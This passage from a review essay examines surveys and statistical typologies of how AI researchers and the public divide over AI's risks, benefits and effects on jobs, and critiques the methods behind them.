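In the same survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed, though the team did not define the term. The answers therefore do not show that most researchers expect AI to remain a normal technology. Those who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than those who disagreed to worry about existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%) and less likely to worry about hype (2% against 10%). They were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Neither of Field's worldviews combines expecting very powerful AI with wanting it developed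 quickly.

### Whether to ask for the probability of extinction

O'Donovan and colleagues chose an open question partly because they object to a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group. For one of these surveys, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023. One question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

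The UCL team argues that asking such a question treats researchers as if they could predict the future, though knowing how to build a model does not make someone a good forecaster. The question also fixes the subject in advance, so a respondent who thinks the real danger is corporate power cannot say so. The team concludes that a set of probabilities hides the diversity and uncertainty that are normal in science.

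Katja Grace, who has led the surveys, answers her critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, arguing that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. Her team also checked whether some kinds of researcher were more likely to take part than others.

Asking for numerical probabilities reveals differences that words can hide, since "a serious risk" may mean 1% to one person and 50% to another. Governments also need to know how likely a danger is, as well as how bad it would be, to decide how much effort it deserves. Researchers can show how much respondents disagree by publishing the full spread of answers. The median answer is evidence of what respondents believe, but it is not a reliable forecast.

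The UCL question has the opposite weakness, because it lets people choose the subject but doesn't measure how likely they think the harm is. Asking the same people both questions would show whether those who name jobs or bias as their main worry also think extinction is unlikely. Without that, it is unclear whether the two surveys' results differ because the groups of researchers differ or because the questions do.

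### What a panel of risk specialists thought

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to estimate probabilities for many kinds of harm. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts included professors, government policymakers, staff of AI safety institutes and risk managers at banks.

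In September 2025 the experts rated 24 risks and could explain their ratings. In October they saw charts of everyone's answers and the reasons given, and could change their own answers. They repeated this in November, and 214 completed all three rounds. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. This let them express uncertainty, which partly answers the UCL team's objection.

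"Catastrophic" outcomes included those far less severe than extinction: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts answered once assuming that organisations take no further measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective ones.

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance with practical measures |
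|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Without new measures, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With new measures, it was above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24. The panel rated the concentration of power, a central concern of the critical scholars, almost exactly as severe as the dangerous capabilities that worry people with the agent view.

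The experts held the developers of general-purpose AI chiefly responsible, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies. Both groups usually had median responsibility scores of 4 or 5 out of 5. Members of the public affected by AI scored 2 or 3 for responsibility but 4 or 5 for vulnerability.

### Groups or a spread of opinion?

The experts agreed much less about priorities. When they picked the three risks that concerned them most, only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, followed by concentration of power at 23.5%. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%. Saeri and colleagues describe the result as "dispersion rather than consensus".

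Experts disagreed most about the extremes of severity. Most expected substantial harm, but they differed sharply on how likely a catastrophe was.

These results do not show whether the experts form groups. An average of about 14% could mean that everyone gave roughly 14%, or that a fifth of the panel said 60% and the rest said 2%. The totals for top concerns could likewise come from scattered choices or from two camps, one choosing weapons and dangerous capabilities and the other choosing power and disinformation. Distinguishing these cases would require checking which risks the same people chose together. The study's main text does not include this analysis, although the data are public.

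The design also makes groups harder to find. Experts rated severity only in their own areas, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people. A specialist in discrimination and a specialist in weapons may have rated no risks in common. Showing experts one another's answers can also make their answers more similar. The best place to look for camps would be the first-round choices of top concerns, which covered all 24 risks.

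According to O'Donovan and colleagues, Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) used latent profile analysis in a survey of 2,352 AI scientists to group them by the risks and benefits they saw in AI. The largest group (40.9%) saw both high risks and high benefits, a view that would have no obvious place on a single scale from optimism to alarm. Another 20.6% were positive and 9.5% were sceptical.

### The argument that "ethics against safety" is a false binary

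Many commentators divide experts into "AI ethics", concerned with present harms, and "AI safety", concerned with future catastrophe. The dispute between the two camps became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. The letter gained over 30,000 signatures, but other researchers working to reduce AI's harms objected that it gave too much attention to speculative risks.

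Bristow and colleagues argue that this division misdescribes the experts. The names "ethics" and "safety" are misleading, because protecting future people is also an ethical aim, and a biased policing system is also a safety problem for the people it targets. Both camps distrust the companies, want stronger regulation and support many of the same policies. There are also many other positions, including those of security professionals, open-source developers and accelerationists. Experts' opinions on whether "intelligence" is measurable, or whether open models are dangerous, do not necessarily depend on their camp.

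They also worry that the division could become self-fulfilling. If people come to think in terms of two sides, those with mixed views may keep quiet, and each side will hear less from people on the other side who partly agree with it.

But Bristow and colleagues also describe real differences between the camps over risk and values. People in AI safety generally think developers will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, while people in AI ethics consider this very unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future. The safety side tends to seek the greatest benefit for the most people, including future generations, whereas the ethics side gives priority to the worst off. Bristow and colleagues' argument shows that the two camps leave some people out and vary internally, but the camps could still be two real groups among several.

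The evidence is also limited, since Bristow and colleagues relied heavily on press articles, blogs and social media posts to describe the two sides. In *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024) divide people differently, contrasting those who expect better technology to solve society's problems with those who stress AI's unacceptable risks. A critical scholar and someone who fears extinction could be on the same side of that division.

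### What maps of the two literatures show

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the divide between AI safety and AI ethics using 6,442 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled each paper as safety, ethics or mixed by its keywords, then labelled authors by their papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same field, and conclude that the divide is structural.

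Yet 51% of the authors with at least two papers had written on both safety and ethics. The 83.1% figure also results partly from the method. A joint paper counts towards the label of everyone who wrote it, so by the study's definitions a "pure" safety author and a "pure" ethics author can never have written a paper together. The team tested its result by shuffling the labels at random, which does not correct for this.

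Other results support the conclusion less strongly. The best-connected 5% of authors were on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two fields. Roytburg and Miller take this as a sign that the connection is fragile, but the figure was still 86.4% when the field labels were shuffled. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels, which is better evidence of separation.

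In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked at what papers discuss instead of who wrote them. They took 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from prominent laboratories and researchers. The ethics papers were distinctive for discussing injustice and facial recognition, and the safety papers for discussing catastrophic risk and hidden "backdoors" in models. Both fields studied how to explain AI decisions, test models properly and make systems follow human values.

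The researchers then used a language model to score how much each paper engaged with the other field, and checked a sample by hand. By this measure, 95.4% of papers were disengaged. Only 32 papers confronted the other field, 26 of them from AI ethics.

This is evidence of separation but hardly of hostility. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension, but their scores cannot show whether a writer deliberately avoided it or was writing about something unrelated. Someone writing about how to make image classifiers more reliable has little reason to mention hiring discrimination. Citations have the same limitation. In 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers, the writers never referred to the other field, which shows what they found relevant rather than what they believed.

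Co-authorship does not reliably show whether researchers agree. Heart surgeons and cancer specialists seldom write papers together, mainly because they have different training, conferences and funding rather than because they disagree. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 lists Bengio, Narayanan and Kapoor among its authors, although Bengio and the other two are leading defenders of opposite views about whether AI will escape control.

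If Converse was right that people learn from their social circle which ideas belong together, separate networks could still produce separate beliefs over time. To test that, researchers would need to ask authors from both fields the same questions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say they did not study communities or worldviews.

### How recruitment creates and hides camps

Expert surveys differ greatly in whom they count as an expert.

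| Study | People approached | Participants | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Mostly authors at one machine-learning conference, with some safety fellows | 111 | About 10% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Authors of AI preprints | 4,260 | 4.3% analysed |
| Grace and colleagues | Authors in leading AI venues | 2,778 | |
| Saeri and colleagues | Specialists in AI risks, including volunteers | 272 | 20% of 826 tracked invitations |

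*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll of 89 people at a Harvard lecture. Before the lecture, their average estimate of existential risk from AI was 50.5%. The estimates of the 25 students, faculty and staff did not differ significantly from those of the other 64 respondents, so the high average probably reflects who chooses to attend such an event.

The same thing can happen less visibly when people decide whether to answer an email. Suppose a camp makes up a share p of all experts, and its members are r times as likely as others to respond. Its share of the respondents will be

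rp / (rp + 1 − p).

If a camp makes up 5% of the people invited to a survey, and its members are eight times as likely to respond as everyone else, it will make up about 30% of the sample. Response rates between 4% and 20% are low enough to allow a large difference of this kind. O'Donovan and colleagues and Saeri and colleagues both acknowledge that people interested in the subject may have been more likely to take part.

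Recruitment can also create a belief cluster. Suppose 90% of safety researchers and 20% of other AI researchers agree that AI will have its own goals, and the same percentages agree that AI could escape control. Within each group, the two answers are unrelated. In a survey with equal numbers from both groups, the answers would correlate at 0.49, which would look like evidence of a worldview. If safety researchers made up 1% of the sample, the correlation would be only 0.03, even though neither group's beliefs had changed.

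A study can also miss a camp by defining expertise narrowly. To join the Delphi panel, people needed either two years in a relevant role, such as at an AI research laboratory or an AI governance organisation, or at least three contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Researchers who think AI is ordinary software have less reason to do such work or volunteer for such a panel, so the study may include few of them. Field's survey was also likely to miss the views of critical scholars, because its respondents were mostly machine-learning authors and none of its statements mentioned bias, surveillance or the power of companies.

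## Public groups based on perceived risks and benefits

Recruitment is less of a problem in surveys of the public, because polling companies can draw on panels that resemble the whole population. The choice of questions still matters just as much. Most studies that sort the public into groups have asked about everyday harms and benefits, not about how capable AI will become. In studies of the public, a "sceptic" is usually someone who distrusts AI or expects little good from it, whereas in the debate between forecasters the word meant someone who doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe.

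### People who expect both great benefits and great harm

In *Whose AI?*, Bao, Krause and colleagues (2022) used latent class analysis to group 2,700 US adults surveyed in February and March 2020. Respondents rated how likely AI was to bring about each of ten outcomes, from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain). The five benefits were a stronger economy, greater national security, better health, less biased decisions and help against terrorism. The five risks were greater inequality, too much power for some people, threats to personal liberties, lost jobs and a change in what it means to be human.

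In 2022, Bao put the same questions to scientists in the United States who had published research on AI (*Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). About 8% of those contacted responded, and the analysis covered 2,199 of them. Bao left out the questions about biased decisions and what it means to be human because the answers did not group clearly with those about either risks or benefits.

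| Group | Expected risks and benefits | US public, 2020 | AI scientists, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative (called "skeptical" among scientists) | High risks, low benefits | 33.3% | 21% |
| Ambivalent | High risks, high benefits | 28.5% | 41% |
| Tepid | Slightly more benefits than risks | 24.0% | |
| Supportive | Low risks, high benefits | | 23% |
| Ambiguous | Moderate risks, moderate benefits | 7.5% | 9% |
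| Indifferent | Low risks, low benefits | 6.6% | 6% |

A single score from pessimism to optimism would merge ambivalent people, who expect high risks and high benefits, with indifferent people, who expect little of either. But some of the people who seem ambivalent may just tend to answer "likely" to anything. All ten questions had the same format, so this habit would look like ambivalence, and a habit of answering "unlikely" would look like indifference. Asking about a few outcomes that almost nobody expects would have helped to separate these habits from actual beliefs.

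No group among the public saw both high benefits and low risks. A newer survey suggests that people with this view are still uncommon. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) reported in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* that 48.6% of Americans surveyed by the University of Wisconsin–Madison in October 2025 thought AI would be mostly or very risky for society, while 25.5% thought it would be mostly or very beneficial. Only 14.4% saw little or no risk, so at most 14.4% could have expected both high benefits and low risks.

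In the same survey, when Eom and colleagues asked people about AI's effects on them personally, the share who saw high risk fell by half, to 24.1%, while the share who saw high benefit hardly changed, at 25.3%. Bao and colleagues asked mainly about society, so questions about people's own lives would probably have produced a smaller negative group.

Some people may also object to AI for reasons that have little to do with its consequences. In 2025, 26.5% of respondents agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of its potential benefits. A typology based only on risks and benefits doesn't group these people separately, so they could fall into any of its groups, depending on what they expect AI to do.

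### How AI scientists differ from the public

Scientists are more positive about AI than the public because they expect more benefit from it and about the same harm. Across the ten questions, the average risk rating was 4.6 in both samples, but the average benefit rating was 4.8 among scientists and 3.9 among the public. Both samples thought the most likely harms were lost jobs and some people gaining too much power. Concern about power is also central to the critical AI scholars' complaints, and the public shared it well before ChatGPT appeared.

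The supportive group exists only among scientists, but this contrast with the public is less sharp than it looks. Bao analysed the two samples separately, so a small number of enthusiastic members of the public could have ended up in the tepid group. The surveys were also two years apart. Bao suggests combining the samples in one analysis, which would show how many scientists and members of the public belong to the same class.

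The scientists' answers confirm that beliefs about AI's dangers are separate from beliefs about its usefulness, since each explained less than 1% of the variation in the other. Ambivalent and indifferent scientists also differed on matters outside the eight questions. For example, 78% of the ambivalent thought citizens should have a say in regulating AI, compared with 61% of the indifferent.

The sceptical fifth of scientists resemble the critical AI scholars. They averaged 3.89 on a five-point scale of concern that AI will worsen racial discrimination, compared with 2.37 for the supportive group. All three groups tended to disagree that regulation of AI applications was sufficient, but the sceptical scientists disagreed most strongly. They averaged 1.87 out of 5, compared with 2.19 for the ambivalent and 2.60 for the supportive.

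These shares conflict with those O'Donovan and colleagues gave for the journal article based on the same survey, in which 20.6% were positive and 9.5% sceptical. Those figures are close to the shares for the sceptical and ambiguous groups in Bao's dissertation. O'Donovan and colleagues may have matched the figures to the wrong groups, or the article may have classified the scientists differently.

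### Groups formed mainly from worries

Rafe and colleagues used answers from 5,255 US adults in an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey. Six of their nine indicators measured how concerned people were about a particular harm: biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, weaker human connection and job losses. The other three covered whether people were more excited or more concerned about AI, whether they trusted it with important decisions, and whether they thought regulation had gone too far or not far enough.

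They chose a model with four classes, although the fit statistics alone did not settle that number:

- **Moderate Skeptics** (17.5%) were typically "somewhat concerned" about each of the six harms. Some 46% distrusted AI with important decisions and 44% thought regulation had not gone far enough.
- **Concerned Pragmatists** (42.8%) were typically "very concerned". Some 68% distrusted AI and 65% thought regulation had not gone far enough.
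- **AI Ambivalent** (10.6%) were the least worried. On each harm, between 46% and 63% were "not too" or "not at all" concerned.
- **Extreme Alarm** (29.1%) were typically "extremely concerned", from 74% of them on job losses to 94% on impersonation and misuse of personal information. Some 79% distrusted AI and 67% thought regulation had not gone far enough.

The class names describe the classes poorly. The "AI Ambivalent" class was the most trusting and the most excited of the four: 38% of its members trusted AI with important decisions, and 44% were more excited than concerned. Rafe and colleagues chose the name because members' answers varied widely, which they took as a sign of uncertainty. But answers can also vary widely because members hold firm opinions that differ.

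Bao and colleagues' ambivalent group expected both serious harm and large benefits, but the class with the same name in the Pew data was the least worried about harm. Someone who read only the labels might wrongly conclude that ambivalence in America had fallen from 28.5% to 10.6% in four years.

The name "Moderate Skeptics" is also misleading, because this class distrusted AI less than the Concerned Pragmatists did. Rafe and colleagues describe its distrust as the second highest, and use this to explain why it rated AI's driving least favourably compared with human driving, but their own figures put its distrust third. If distrust explained these ratings, the Extreme Alarm class should have rated AI's driving lowest, but it rated AI more favourably than the Moderate Skeptics did.

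Almost all the indicators were about concern, so the study could not have found a group like Bao and colleagues' ambivalent one. In the closest question, people could answer "more excited", "more concerned" or equally excited and concerned. Someone who expects AI to bring both a cure for cancer and mass unemployment could give the same middle answer as someone who expects neither. Worries about unemployment might then put the first person in the Extreme Alarm group, and the results would not show that they also had high hopes.

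Demand for regulation was about 21 points higher among Concerned Pragmatists than among Moderate Skeptics, but only 2 points higher in the Extreme Alarm class than among Concerned Pragmatists. Once people are very concerned, further alarm seems to make little difference to whether they want more regulation, though it may affect how strict they want the rules to be.

Demographic and political characteristics together only weakly predicted which class a person belonged to. The clearest difference was between men and women, with men having about twice the odds of women of being in the least worried class rather than among the Concerned Pragmatists. People aged 65 and over were less likely than those aged 30 to 49 to be in either the least worried or the most worried class.

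### Hong Kong and South Korea

*Perils, power and promises* (Shum and Lau, 2024) surveyed 740 smartphone users aged 45 to 78 in Hong Kong in June 2023. It measured the dangers they saw in AI, the benefits they expected, and how powerful they thought AI was compared with people. Latent profile analysis sorted them into three groups. Enthusiasts (18.4%) scored high on benefits and power but low on danger, Skeptics (12.3%) did the reverse, and the Indecisive (69.3%) were moderate on all three.

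Shum and Lau conclude that most of their respondents were ambivalent, but their Indecisive group is closer to the group Bao and colleagues call ambiguous, who saw moderate risks and moderate benefits. Because the Indecisive make up 69% of the sample, their views have to be fairly close to its average, so "moderate" may mean little more than "typical of these respondents".

In the Hong Kong study, the people who thought AI most powerful also saw the least danger in it. Experts who hold the agent view, by contrast, fear AI because of what it will be able to do. The Hong Kong result may be particular to older smartphone users in one city, and Enthusiasts were more often male, better off and confident with their devices. But it shows that people can think AI is very capable without being alarmed by it.

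The South Korean study was instead designed to help companies find customers willing to try new AI services. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Who Wants to Try AI?*, analysed a February 2023 survey of 625 people supplied by a telecommunications company. They grouped respondents by their relationship with their telecoms provider, their awareness of technology problems (such as a lawsuit over network fees) and their general trust in AI.

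| Group | Share | Relationship with provider (1–5) | Awareness of problems (1–5) | Trust in AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 14.7% | 3.26 | 2.47 | 1.86 |
| Balanced | 34.8% | 3.43 | 2.57 | 3 |
| Uninterested | 1% | 1.12 | 1.88 | 3 |
| Confident | 41.4% | 3.45 | 2.72 | 4 |
| Enthusiastic | 8% | 3.74 | 2.89 | 5 |

These profiles are little more than the answers to a single question about trust. An average of exactly 5 on a five-point scale means that every Enthusiastic respondent chose 5. The other whole-number averages suggest that the Balanced all chose 3 and the Confident all chose 4, leaving the Cautious with 1 or 2. These answers would give the full sample's trust scores a standard deviation of 0.88, which is what Lee and colleagues report.

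The Uninterested, six people who disliked their telecoms provider, are the only group that does not correspond to an answer to the trust question. The fit statistics were much better for five groups than for four, probably because with five groups the model could match the separate answers to that question. This study therefore gives no independent evidence that South Koreans fall into distinct types.

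### Segments from a pollster and a campaign group

YouGov's *How do Americans actually feel about AI?* reports that 37% of Americans are "AI optimists", 34% are "AI abstainers" and 29% are "AI ignorant". The polling company based these segments on people's attitudes, understanding and use of AI, in a three-stage study that combined qualitative research with surveys in 2023 and 2024.

YouGov's public summary does not give the number of respondents, the questions or the grouping method, and refers readers to a downloadable report. The group names mix an attitude (optimism), a behaviour (abstaining) and a lack of knowledge (ignorance). Someone could know little about AI, avoid using it and still be optimistic about it, so their group depends on which characteristic the pollster puts first.

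The Seismic Foundation, which campaigns for action on AI's risks, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025 for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). Respondents saw 15 pairs of opposed statements about AI and the wider world and placed themselves between the two statements in each pair. The researchers combined the answers into a smaller number of scores, then used a mixture model, a method related to latent class analysis, to divide respondents into 20 segments.

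They chose 20 because of the BIC, and selected five segments whose members were both unusually concerned about AI (or likely to see their own jobs as exposed to it) and unusually willing to take civic action. The paper describes two of these:

- **Tech-Positive Urbanites**, about 20 million people by the researchers' estimate, use AI a great deal and trust it more than most people do. They also worry about their jobs, and are twice as likely as average to say that AI could soon do almost everything they do at work.
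- **World Guardians**, about 31 million people, feel that their own jobs are fairly safe but worry about society and future generations. In this segment, 60% think there is too little regulation of AI.

The two segments represent roughly 4% and 7% of adults in the five countries. They are useful to a campaign looking for supporters, but Trippenbach and colleagues chose them for their concern and activism, so they cannot show how the public as a whole divides. The paper explains the statistical steps and includes the formulas, but the full methodology is in a separate report. This detail makes the paper much easier to assess than YouGov's summary, though it does not show that the 20 segments would appear again in another sample.

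Both segments are worried, one mainly about its members' own prospects and the other mainly about society. Eom and colleagues' questions revealed the same distinction.

### Which groups recur

| Study | Year of survey | Country | Sample | Indicators | Groups and shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | 2020 | US | 2,700 adults | Likelihood of ten risks and benefits | 5: negative 33.3%, ambivalent 28.5%, tepid 24.0%, ambiguous 7.5%, indifferent 6.6% |
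| Lee and colleagues | 2023 | South Korea | 625 online panel members | Relationship with telecoms provider, awareness of technology problems, trust in AI | 5: Confident 41.4%, Balanced 34.8%, Cautious 14.7%, Enthusiastic 8%, Uninterested 1% |
| Shum and Lau | 2023 | Hong Kong | 740 smartphone users aged 45 and over | AI's dangers, power and benefits | 3: Indecisive 69.3%, Enthusiasts 18.4%, Skeptics 12.3% |
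| YouGov | 2023–24 | US | Not in public summary | Attitudes, understanding and use | 3: optimists 37%, abstainers 34%, "AI ignorant" 29% |
| Rafe and colleagues | 2024 | US | 5,255 adults | Six worries, plus excitement, trust and regulation | 4: Concerned Pragmatists 42.8%, Extreme Alarm 29.1%, Moderate Skeptics 17.5%, AI Ambivalent 10.6% |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 2025 | US, UK, France, Germany, Poland | About 10,000 | 15 pairs of opposed statements | 20, including World Guardians (about 7%) and Tech-Positive Urbanites (about 4%) |

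Every study except YouGov's found a worried or distrustful group, but its size depends heavily on the questions. The Hong Kong Skeptics were 12% of their sample, while the two most worried classes in the Pew data add up to 72%. In the United States in 2020, 33% were in Bao and colleagues' negative group, but their ambivalent group also expected high risks, and together the two groups made up 62%. Comparing the 33% with Pew's 72% therefore overstates the rise in worry since 2020. The 10-point difference between 62% and 72% could easily come from asking how concerned people are instead of how likely they think a harm is. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of opinion surveys, also found mixed evidence about how attitudes are changing.

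Most of the studies also found a group favourable to AI, though the groups' names can hide the similarity. The Hong Kong Enthusiasts, the South Korean Enthusiastic group and the "AI Ambivalent" in the Pew data all had relatively positive views of AI, and each made up between 8% and 18% of its sample. The middle groups are harder to compare because whether a group counts as "moderate" depends on the answer options and on how the rest of the sample responded.

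The group that expects both great benefits and great harm appears only if a survey lets people express both. Bao and colleagues found this group, and the Tech-Positive Urbanites are a narrower example. Separate questions do not guarantee that the group will appear, however. Shum and Lau measured danger and benefit separately, and their three profiles still ran in a simple order from enthusiasm to distrust. With only three profiles, a small group that scored high on both could have been counted among the Indecisive.

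Wang, Boerman and colleagues (2025), in *The artificial intelligence divide*, sorted 1,088 Dutch people into five groups by their knowledge of AI, their skills and their attitudes. A survey of attitudes alone might have combined two of these groups, the "expert skeptics" and the "unskilled skeptics". The expert skeptics are evidence against the idea that people distrust AI only because they know little about it.

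Researchers have also grouped people by their expectations about jobs and prices, as PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025), a study of Latin America, sorted people into four classes by demographics, economic outlook, political attitudes and trust in institutions, without using their fear of AI. In 2023, the share giving the most fearful answer about AI ranged from 15% to 17% across the classes. Some of these differences were statistically significant, but they are too small to make class a useful predictor of a person's fear of AI.

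### Beliefs about losing control

Neither the nine indicators in the Pew data nor Bao and colleagues' ten outcomes include human extinction or losing control of AI. "Extreme Alarm" therefore refers to alarm about matters such as impersonation, privacy and jobs. Some members of that group may also fear extinction, but the data cannot show how many. Someone who feared extinction and little else could even have been placed in the least worried class.

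In October 2025, 41.5% of Eom and colleagues' respondents agreed that generative AI systems can only do what humans tell them to do, and 33.3% disagreed. Experts have a similar dispute over whether AI is a tool or an agent, although the survey question was about present systems. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI.

People who share one of those answers might fall into different groups based on everyday risks. Someone who thinks AI only follows instructions could be relaxed about it, or could fear the governments and companies giving the instructions. Someone with that fear would belong in Bao and colleagues' negative group despite holding the tool view.

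Trippenbach and colleagues also tested 18 campaign messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Respondents repeatedly saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Among six themes, messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last. Campaigners can use these rankings to see which subjects are more likely to prompt people to sign a petition or contact a politician. Like O'Donovan and colleagues' question about researchers' main worry, the rankings do not measure how many people think extinction is possible.

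## Public groups based on expected effects on work and prices

Two people can be equally worried about AI but want different responses to it because they expect it to do harm in different ways. Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues therefore grouped Americans and Canadians by their "causal beliefs" about AI, meaning who they think gains from it, who loses, and how.

Suppose an insurance company buys an AI system that can do half of its claims clerks' work. One customer expects the clerks to handle more claims, the company to grow and premiums to fall. Another expects the company to lay off half the clerks and keep the savings. They agree about what the AI can do but disagree about what the company will do with it, so only the second customer has a reason to want a tax on automation.

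### Four types of belief

The team surveyed 6,056 people through the polling company YouGov in November 2023. According to Magistro (2026) in *Mapping the Mindsets*, the main questions included whether people expected AI to complement or replace workers, raise or lower wages, and increase or decrease hiring. PsyPost adds that other questions covered consumer prices and product quality. The team used latent class analysis to sort respondents into four types and reported the results in *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, which *Public Opinion Quarterly* published in 2026 under a slightly longer title.

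| Type | Expected effects of AI | Policies its members tend to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Complementers | Better-skilled workers, new jobs, higher wages, lower prices | Retraining, education, wage insurance |
| Substituters | Fewer jobs, lower wages, more inequality, harm to consumers | Automation taxes, heavy regulation of AI, limits on immigration |
| Skeptics | Doubtful, or without decisive views | |
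| Uncertains | Unsure | |

In *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* (2024), Magistro, Borwein and their colleagues describe the Substituters as the larger of the two main groups and the Complementers as "only slightly smaller". Neither view of AI was therefore dominant, but this comparison doesn't show how many people fell outside both groups.

Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree* mentions only two of the four types, Complementers and Substituters, and attributes them to people's responses to 81 scenarios. That seems to confuse two parts of the survey. The four types came from separate questions about AI's effects. The scenarios were part of an experiment in which each person read four of them, either all about AI or all about companies moving work abroad. For people who read only about work moving abroad, the scenario responses couldn't show what they believed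 about AI.

Magistro's descriptions of the Skeptics also differ. In *Mapping the Mindsets* they are "highly doubtful" of AI's promised impacts, but in the summary of her new Russell Sage Foundation grant, *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*, they "lack decisive views". Confidence that AI will change little is a definite belief, whereas people without decisive views are hard to tell apart from the Uncertains. Skeptics may have mostly chosen middle answers such as "no change", while Uncertains chose "don't know". A middle answer can express either a firm forecast or indifference, which would account for both descriptions. Until that is clear, there isn't enough evidence to count the Skeptics as people who doubt AI's capabilities.

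Of the two main types, Complementers expect AI to have good effects on everything, and Substituters expect bad effects on everything, including prices. Yet companies usually replace workers with machines to cut costs, and lower costs often mean lower prices. In one of the team's scenarios, AI halved the price of smartphones while eliminating a quarter of factory jobs. A person who expects that future agrees with the Substituters about jobs and with the Complementers about prices, but none of the four types combines these views. Some Substituters may have concluded that companies will keep the savings. Others may dislike AI and answer negatively each time, in which case their answers reflect a general attitude rather than a theory about the economy.

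### How well the types predict policy views

The main policy difference is between helping workers adapt and protecting the jobs they have. Wage insurance, which Complementers tend to favour, makes up part of the loss when a displaced worker has to take a lower-paid job, while automation taxes are meant to prevent job losses.

Magistro writes that Substituters are "significantly more likely" to support restrictive policies. In a survey this large, a statistically significant difference can still be small. If each of the two main types had 2,000 members, a gap of about three percentage points would pass the usual statistical test.

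The types also have much in common. *The Coming AI Backlash* (2025), an essay that Magistro co-wrote for *Foreign Affairs*, reports average support for policies in the scenario experiment on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support). Retraining averaged 4, followed by regulation and then social spending. Immigration restrictions averaged 3.4 and trade restrictions 3.2. If a third of respondents had opposed retraining, with an average of 2, everyone else would have had to give it a 5 for the overall average to reach 4. So Substituters probably want restrictions as well as retraining.

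### Party and vote choice

The types also predict how people vote. In the United States, Substituters were more likely to side with the Republicans and Complementers with the Democrats. The team concludes that politicians could easily turn these beliefs into a partisan issue.

But many Substituters may want less immigration because they are Republicans, whatever they think of AI. Republicans in the survey gave immigration restrictions an average of 4.0, higher than they gave any other policy. (This contradicts the essay's claim that respondents of every party preferred retraining.) Substituters' support for automation taxes is better evidence that their beliefs about AI matter, since Republicans do not usually favour new taxes on business.

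The party pattern may also have changed since 2023. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

### Does the belief produce the policy view?

Research on other subjects has produced contradictory evidence on whether people's beliefs about a problem's causes predict their support for policies, according to *When and Why Beliefs About the Causes of a Policy Problem* (2026).

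The scenario experiment gives stronger evidence than the four types do, because it randomly assigned the effects each person read about. In the experiment, reported in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization* (*American Journal of Political Science*), people generally supported AI more than globalisation, but their support fell when AI came with job losses. In the United States, Republicans became more sceptical when AI threatened employment, while Democrats stayed generally optimistic. Expected job losses therefore affect views of AI, at least among Republicans.

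People's expectations about work and prices do not determine which remedy they choose. The essay cites work by the political scientist Nicole Wu, who told Americans that robots threaten employment. Republicans became markedly more hostile to immigrants, whereas Democrats turned against trade. Both groups had received the same warning, which concerned neither immigrants nor imports.

*What is Work For?* (2026) divides workers by what they want from a job. In its UK sample of about 1,500, people who expected AI to hurt jobs in their industry were more likely to think the political and economic system was "rigged". Among those who work mainly for the money, and among those who value the work itself, this expectation was also associated with more support for redistributing income. These are correlations, but they suggest that in Britain the fear behind the Substituters' outlook can accompany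 left-wing economic views.

Converse's account of belief systems would predict this. A person who expects AI to destroy jobs has a reason to want protection, but that belief gives them little basis for choosing between taxing the machines, keeping out foreign workers and redistributing the profits. People probably take their policy preferences from the politicians and commentators they already follow. Political outlook may also influence whether people expect AI to destroy jobs. In Latin American surveys of more than 48,000 people, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) found that education and political orientation were the most consistent predictors of fear of losing jobs to AI and robots.

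### Politicians and their constituents

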